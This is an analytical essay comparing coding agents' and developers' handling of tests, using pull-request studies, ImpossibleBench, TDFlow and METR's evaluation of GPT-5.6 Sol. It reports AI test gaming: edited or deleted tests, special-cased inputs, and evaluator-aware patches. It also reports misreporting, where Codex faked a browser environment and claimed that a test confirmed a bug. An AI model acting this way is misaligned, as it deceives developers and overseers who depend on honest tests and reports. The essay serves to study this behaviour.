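Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* that the share of agents' pull requests that added or changed a test file grew from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. The share for Codex, OpenAI's agent, rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, while the share for Devin, another company's agent, stayed at about a third. Any single figure for "agents" therefore averages different products over a period of change.

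### Comparing within the same projects

The first comparison pooled all the projects, which can mislead. In an invented example, people change tests in 80% of their pull requests to a careful project and agents in 85%, while in a careless project the figures are 20% and 30%. Agents change tests more often in both projects. But if 90% of the human pull requests and only half of the agents' come from the careful project, the pooled rates are 74% for people and 57.5% for agents, so people seem to change tests far more often.

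In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests within projects. They collected 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026, of which 18,375 showed traces of an agent. Every project had at least ten pull requests with such traces and ten without. Their statistical model let the baseline and the gap between agents and people vary by project, and adjusted for the size of the change.

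Across all projects, 60.1% of agents' pull requests and 59.4% of people's changed test code. Within a typical project, agents changed tests clearly more often, but the difference doesn't show in the combined figures because agents did more of their work in projects that test less. The table gives the statistical model's predictions for a typical project. All rows but the first cover only pull requests that change both the program and its tests, and the 34.5% is calculated from the published difference.

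| What the pull request does | People | Agents | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes any test code | 45.8% | 55.0% | 1.65 (1.46–1.88) |
| Adds a test of the code it changes | 34.5% | 43.3% | 1.56 (1.42–1.72) |
| Changes an existing test of that code | 26.4% | 21.7% | 0.76 (0.69–0.85) |
| Deletes a test of that code | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.77 (0.66–0.91) |
| Deletes some other test | 7.2% | 4.6% | 0.61 (0.52–0.71) |

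The differences are in the same direction as in the smaller study, but the gaps in changing and deleting tests are much narrower. Part of the original gap probably came from which projects used agents, although the two studies also differ in the languages they covered and how they classified changes.

The results varied across projects, with agents changing test code more often than people in 272 of the 391 projects and less often in 114. The projects were typically small, with a median of 3 stars and 3 people submitting pull requests, so the results may not apply to the large projects in the studies of human code.

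As in the comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the two groups' work comes from the same projects and periods, but the tasks may differ, and some of the work counted as human may have been done by a model. Developers may give agents the work that calls for new tests and keep the work that requires understanding old ones.

### Deleted, weakened and skipped tests

In the larger study, agents deleted tests less often than people did, whether or not the tests called code that the pull request changed. The gap was smallest for tests that called changed code. Milanese and colleagues point out that the code change itself often forces such deletions, as it did for most of those that Bhatta and colleagues examined. For other tests, the gap appeared mainly in large pull requests. At 1,000 changed lines, 14.2% of people's pull requests deleted an unrelated test, compared with 9.2% of agents'.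 Merged Java code therefore shows no sign that agents habitually delete inconvenient tests, although the researchers did not check why each test was deleted.

Weakened tests are harder to assess. When agents changed an existing test, they removed at least one assertion about as often as people did (14.0% against 13.9%), and they added at least one assertion more often (23.5% against 19.6%). But the study counts an edited assertion as one removed and one added, so loosening the bank's check from `== 1` to `>= 0` looks the same in these figures as correcting an expected value.

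A narrower measure counts tests that had a check of their own before the change and none after it. This was true of 458 of the 57,858 tests modified in agents' pull requests (0.79%) and 1,658 of the 336,752 modified in people's (0.49%). The pooled odds ratio of about 1.6 would suggest that agents do this more, but the within-project model's odds ratio of 0.008 for a typical project would suggest that they almost never do it.

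The two ratios come from the same tests but point in opposite directions because the losses are concentrated in a few projects. The model estimates that agents lose checks more often than people in 22% of projects, and in seven projects the evidence for that is clear. In the others, losses are rare for both groups. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers. That seems right, especially since some of the losses may be harmless, as when somebody moves a check into a helper method.

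The study doesn't report skipped tests separately. It would probably count an annotation that disables a test as a change to the test, and a commented-out test as a deletion. People disable tests in only about one commit in 130, so agents could do it several times as often without the excess being noticeable among ordinary changes. There is no good matched count of disabled tests for agents and people.

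Of the tests that agents added in pull requests, 6.4% had no assertion or other explicit check, compared with 10.6% of the tests people added. Some of that difference may be a matter of style, because people more often put their checks in helper methods, and the study didn't count those. Otherwise the new tests were similar, with about the same length and number of assertions.

In pull requests that changed only tests, however, agents' tests ran 44.5% of the code in the classes they exercised, compared with 55.6% for people's tests. Only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups, so this result is shaky.

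Tests written by models may be structured like people's tests and still find fewer bugs. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports that everyone he has talked to who cares about testing thinks models write poor tests by default. He quotes Em Chu, a compiler engineer, who describes their standard as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Luu also found that the people most impressed by models' tests had previously done almost no testing. This is opinion from a group with high standards, but the pull-request studies don't contradict it, because none of them measured whether a test would catch a fault.

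### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

The hard part of measuring test gaming is deciding whether a given pass was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, removes that difficulty by making an honest pass impossible. Suppose the specification for the bank's `fee` function sets a minimum fee of 1, and the test says this:

```python
def test_minimum_fee():
    assert fee(10) == 2
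```

When a test contradicts the specification, a program cannot satisfy both. The right response is to follow the specification, let the test fail and report the contradiction. A model that passes the test has gamed it, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

Zhong and colleagues built such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real projects. They found that leading models frequently cheated and that stronger models generally cheated more. According to *Truthgate* (2026), which reuses the LiveCodeBench tasks, cheating was especially common on the SWE-bench tasks. The methods included changing the tests, special-casing their inputs, and subtler tricks that left the test file unchanged.

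The link between model strength and cheating suggests that better models won't remove the problem by themselves. It may partly reflect ability, since a weak model can fail at cheating just as it can fail at the task. The models date from 2025, so their cheating rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

The benchmark measures what a model does when it cannot pass the tests honestly. Most failing tests in ordinary work can be passed by fixing the code, so the cheating rate on impossible tasks will overstate how often a model cheats on ordinary ones. Whether passing a test counts as cheating also depends on the instructions. If a colleague gave a programmer a specification that called for 1 and a test that expected 2, without saying which was newer, writing the program to pass the test might be an honest guess. It is cheating if the instructions make clear that the specification comes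 first.

No programmers took these tasks, so even a high rate doesn't show that models game tests more than people do. The closest human evidence comes from Kratzke's students, who special-cased tests to get marks, but their exercises could be solved honestly. A simple experiment would be to pay programmers for each task they pass, include some impossible tasks, and count how many of those they pass.

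### Categories that depend on reading the model's reasoning

*ImpossibleBench* needs only the test result. Other researchers sort cheating by reading what the model did, and their categories vary in how serious the behaviour is. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes several in repair tasks:

- **Tampering with the means of judging**, which covers changes to tests, expected outputs, assertions and skips.
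- **Overfitting to visible tests**, which is special-casing and its relatives.
- **Patching with the evaluator in mind**, where the agent considers hidden tests or the benchmark's scoring when it decides on a final change.

One example of the first category is mild. An agent working on a task from Django, a Python framework for websites, noted an instruction not to modify the tests in any way, then wrote and ran a separate test file. It added a file to a place it was told to leave alone, but careful programmers also write new tests for bugs. A rate that includes such cases measures something different from a rate of deleted assertions.

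Researchers have no practical way to compare the third category with human behavior. They can find it only because agents write down their reasoning, which programmers don't do while they fix a bug. If a programmer thinks "the reviewer only checks the first page," researchers have nothing to count. It is therefore hard to show that this behavior is new with models.

Model developers have reported gaming too. Milanese and colleagues cite *ImpossibleBench* and the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2025 report on that model, for cases in which agents edited expected values or deleted tests instead of fixing the code. The system card is good evidence that this happens, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. But it describes a model, so it can't show how often people do the same.

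*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of gaming in long coding tasks, cites a finding by Thaman that the rate of exploits rose from 0.6% to 13.9% with further reinforcement learning. If the models compared were otherwise alike, that training caused the rise.

### Seven cases in 800 runs

Cheating rates can be much lower when the tests can be passed and the agent can't edit them. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) splits a repair among several specialised agents. One reads the project and proposes a change, and others each investigate a single failing test and report back. The system gets the human-written tests in advance, which could encourage cheating because the agents have the exact tests they must pass.

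Three programmers then read the changes and logs from 300 tasks in one version of SWE-bench and 500 in another, looking for 13 signs of what the team calls test hacking. The signs fall into three groups:

| What changes | Signs |
|---|---|
| The tests | Edited tests, skipped or disabled tests, weaker assertions, altered test data |
| The surroundings | A manipulated environment, test settings, package versions or environment variables |
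| The program | Arbitrary edits that only make the test pass, code that runs only under test, behaviour altered to suit the test, fixed outputs, constants copied from the tests |

A run counted as hacking if at least two of the three programmers flagged it. Seven runs met this standard, four in the first set and three in the second, for a rate of 0.9%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.8%. The team couldn't run 67 of the 800 tasks, and excluding those brings the rate closer to 1%.

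The low rate is partly due to the design. TDFlow prevented agents from changing the test folders, let them see only the project's own files, and repeatedly reminded them to solve the underlying problem. This made most of the signs in the first row nearly impossible, so the 7 cases probably belong to the other two rows, although Han and colleagues give no breakdown. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and the result may not hold for other models.

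One of the signs, "behaviour altered to suit the test", is also hard to apply. Altering behaviour this way is cheating if the test is wrong, but it is what a programmer should do if the test states the requirement. The three readers had to judge intent from the logs, so a stricter or looser panel could have reached a different count.

TDFlow has no human comparison group either. The maintainers' original fixes can't serve as one, because the tests generally arrived with the fix, so nobody was trying to satisfy tests written by somebody else. Without a human group, we can't tell whether the 0.9% rate is higher than people's or about the same.

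### When cheating changes the measurement

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, found that cheating could decide the result of an evaluation. In June 2026 it used a set of software tasks to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, rather than how long the model can run.

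METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and classed a run as cheating if the model broke the rules or exploited a loophole. The estimate then depended on what METR did with those runs:

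| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

How cheating is counted can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves five honestly, cheats on three and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds on 50% of the tasks, so its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is eight hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 80%, so its horizon is longer than eight hours. Leaving out the three cheating runs gives 5 of 7, or 71%.

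The 24-fold range therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. A modest number of cheating runs on the longest tasks could produce it, because few tasks are that long and each one has a large effect on the estimate. Leaving the runs out doesn't solve the problem, since it discards the data from several of those tasks. R&D World gives the interval for the 71-hour figure as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said it considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

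METR's judgement of what counts as cheating affects the result as much as the model's behaviour does, and METR says the result depends heavily on how it detected and treated the attempts. Detecting gaming is a general difficulty in this work. *SpecBench* reports that EvilGenie, the benchmark that holds back some test cases, caught more gaming with a language model judging the solutions than with the held-back tests.

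OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. Because the published result is unflattering to OpenAI, this approval is a weaker reason to doubt it than it would otherwise be.

The evaluation's scale consists of human completion times, but knowing that a person needs eight hours for a task doesn't show how often a person would cheat on it. METR's definition of cheating also covers more than tests, so even a human cheating rate on these tasks would not measure test gaming alone. The finding therefore doesn't establish that models amplify test gaming.

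### What reaches a pull request

A gamed test has to get past at least one person before it appears in a study of merged code. Whoever is running the agent can notice it and ask for a proper fix, and a reviewer can reject it or ask for changes. Here is an invented case in which people and agents end up with the same rate:

| Out of 100 changes | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen a test at first | 10 | 3 |
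| The author repairs the test before submitting | 6 | 1 |
| A reviewer has it repaired | 2 | 0 |
| Still loosened when merged | 2 | 2 |

A study of merged pull requests would find the same 2% rate of loosened tests for people and agents, which might lead readers to conclude that they share the defect. A study of first attempts would find, also correctly, that agents loosened tests more than three times as often as people.

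Luu describes a case of this filter. In 2025 he asked Codex to find which commit had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible commit and reported that a test confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which looked convincing. He then tried the steps by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to make the bug appear. He remarks that an employer would fire a person for that. Because Luu caught the problem first, no pull-request study could count it.

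The filter isn't equally strong for every agent. Haque and colleagues recorded what became of agents' pull requests that included tests, in projects with more than 100 stars:

| Agent | Merged, of those closed | Initial tests changed again later |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 85.2% | 4% |
| Claude Code | 72.1% | 34% |
| Cursor | 71.6% | 39% |
| Copilot | 56.8% | 45% |
| Devin | 44.1% | 59% |

Projects never merged a large part of the work by Copilot and Devin, and many of the agents' initial tests were changed after submission. The researchers couldn't reliably tell agents' later commits from people's, so the agents may have made these changes themselves. The rejections may have little to do with tests, since for most agents, projects merged pull requests with and without tests at about the same rate.

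At the other extreme, half of Codex's pull requests with tests closed within about a minute. That is too little time to review a substantial change, so any checking must have happened before the pull request was opened. The larger study by Milanese and colleagues found something similar in Java, where projects merged agents' pull requests after a median of 0.6 hours and people's after 9.7 hours. That study covers only merged pull requests, while the smaller one selected them by stars, language and whether they changed anything, so it probably includes some that projects rejected.

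Agents do little of this filtering unprompted. In *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents extended their own code through several stages without being told whether earlier stages had worked. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. These were unintentional errors rather than gamed tests, but they suggest that an author who relies on the agent to check its own work loses much of the filtering.

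People also fix some of their own bad code before submitting it, and nobody records this. If a programmer hard-codes an answer and replaces it before committing, the project's history doesn't show it. A reviewer can compare a loosened test in an agent's pull request with people's pull requests in the same project. But a loosened test in an agent's unreviewed working files can only be compared with what people write before they commit, and there is no published rate for that.
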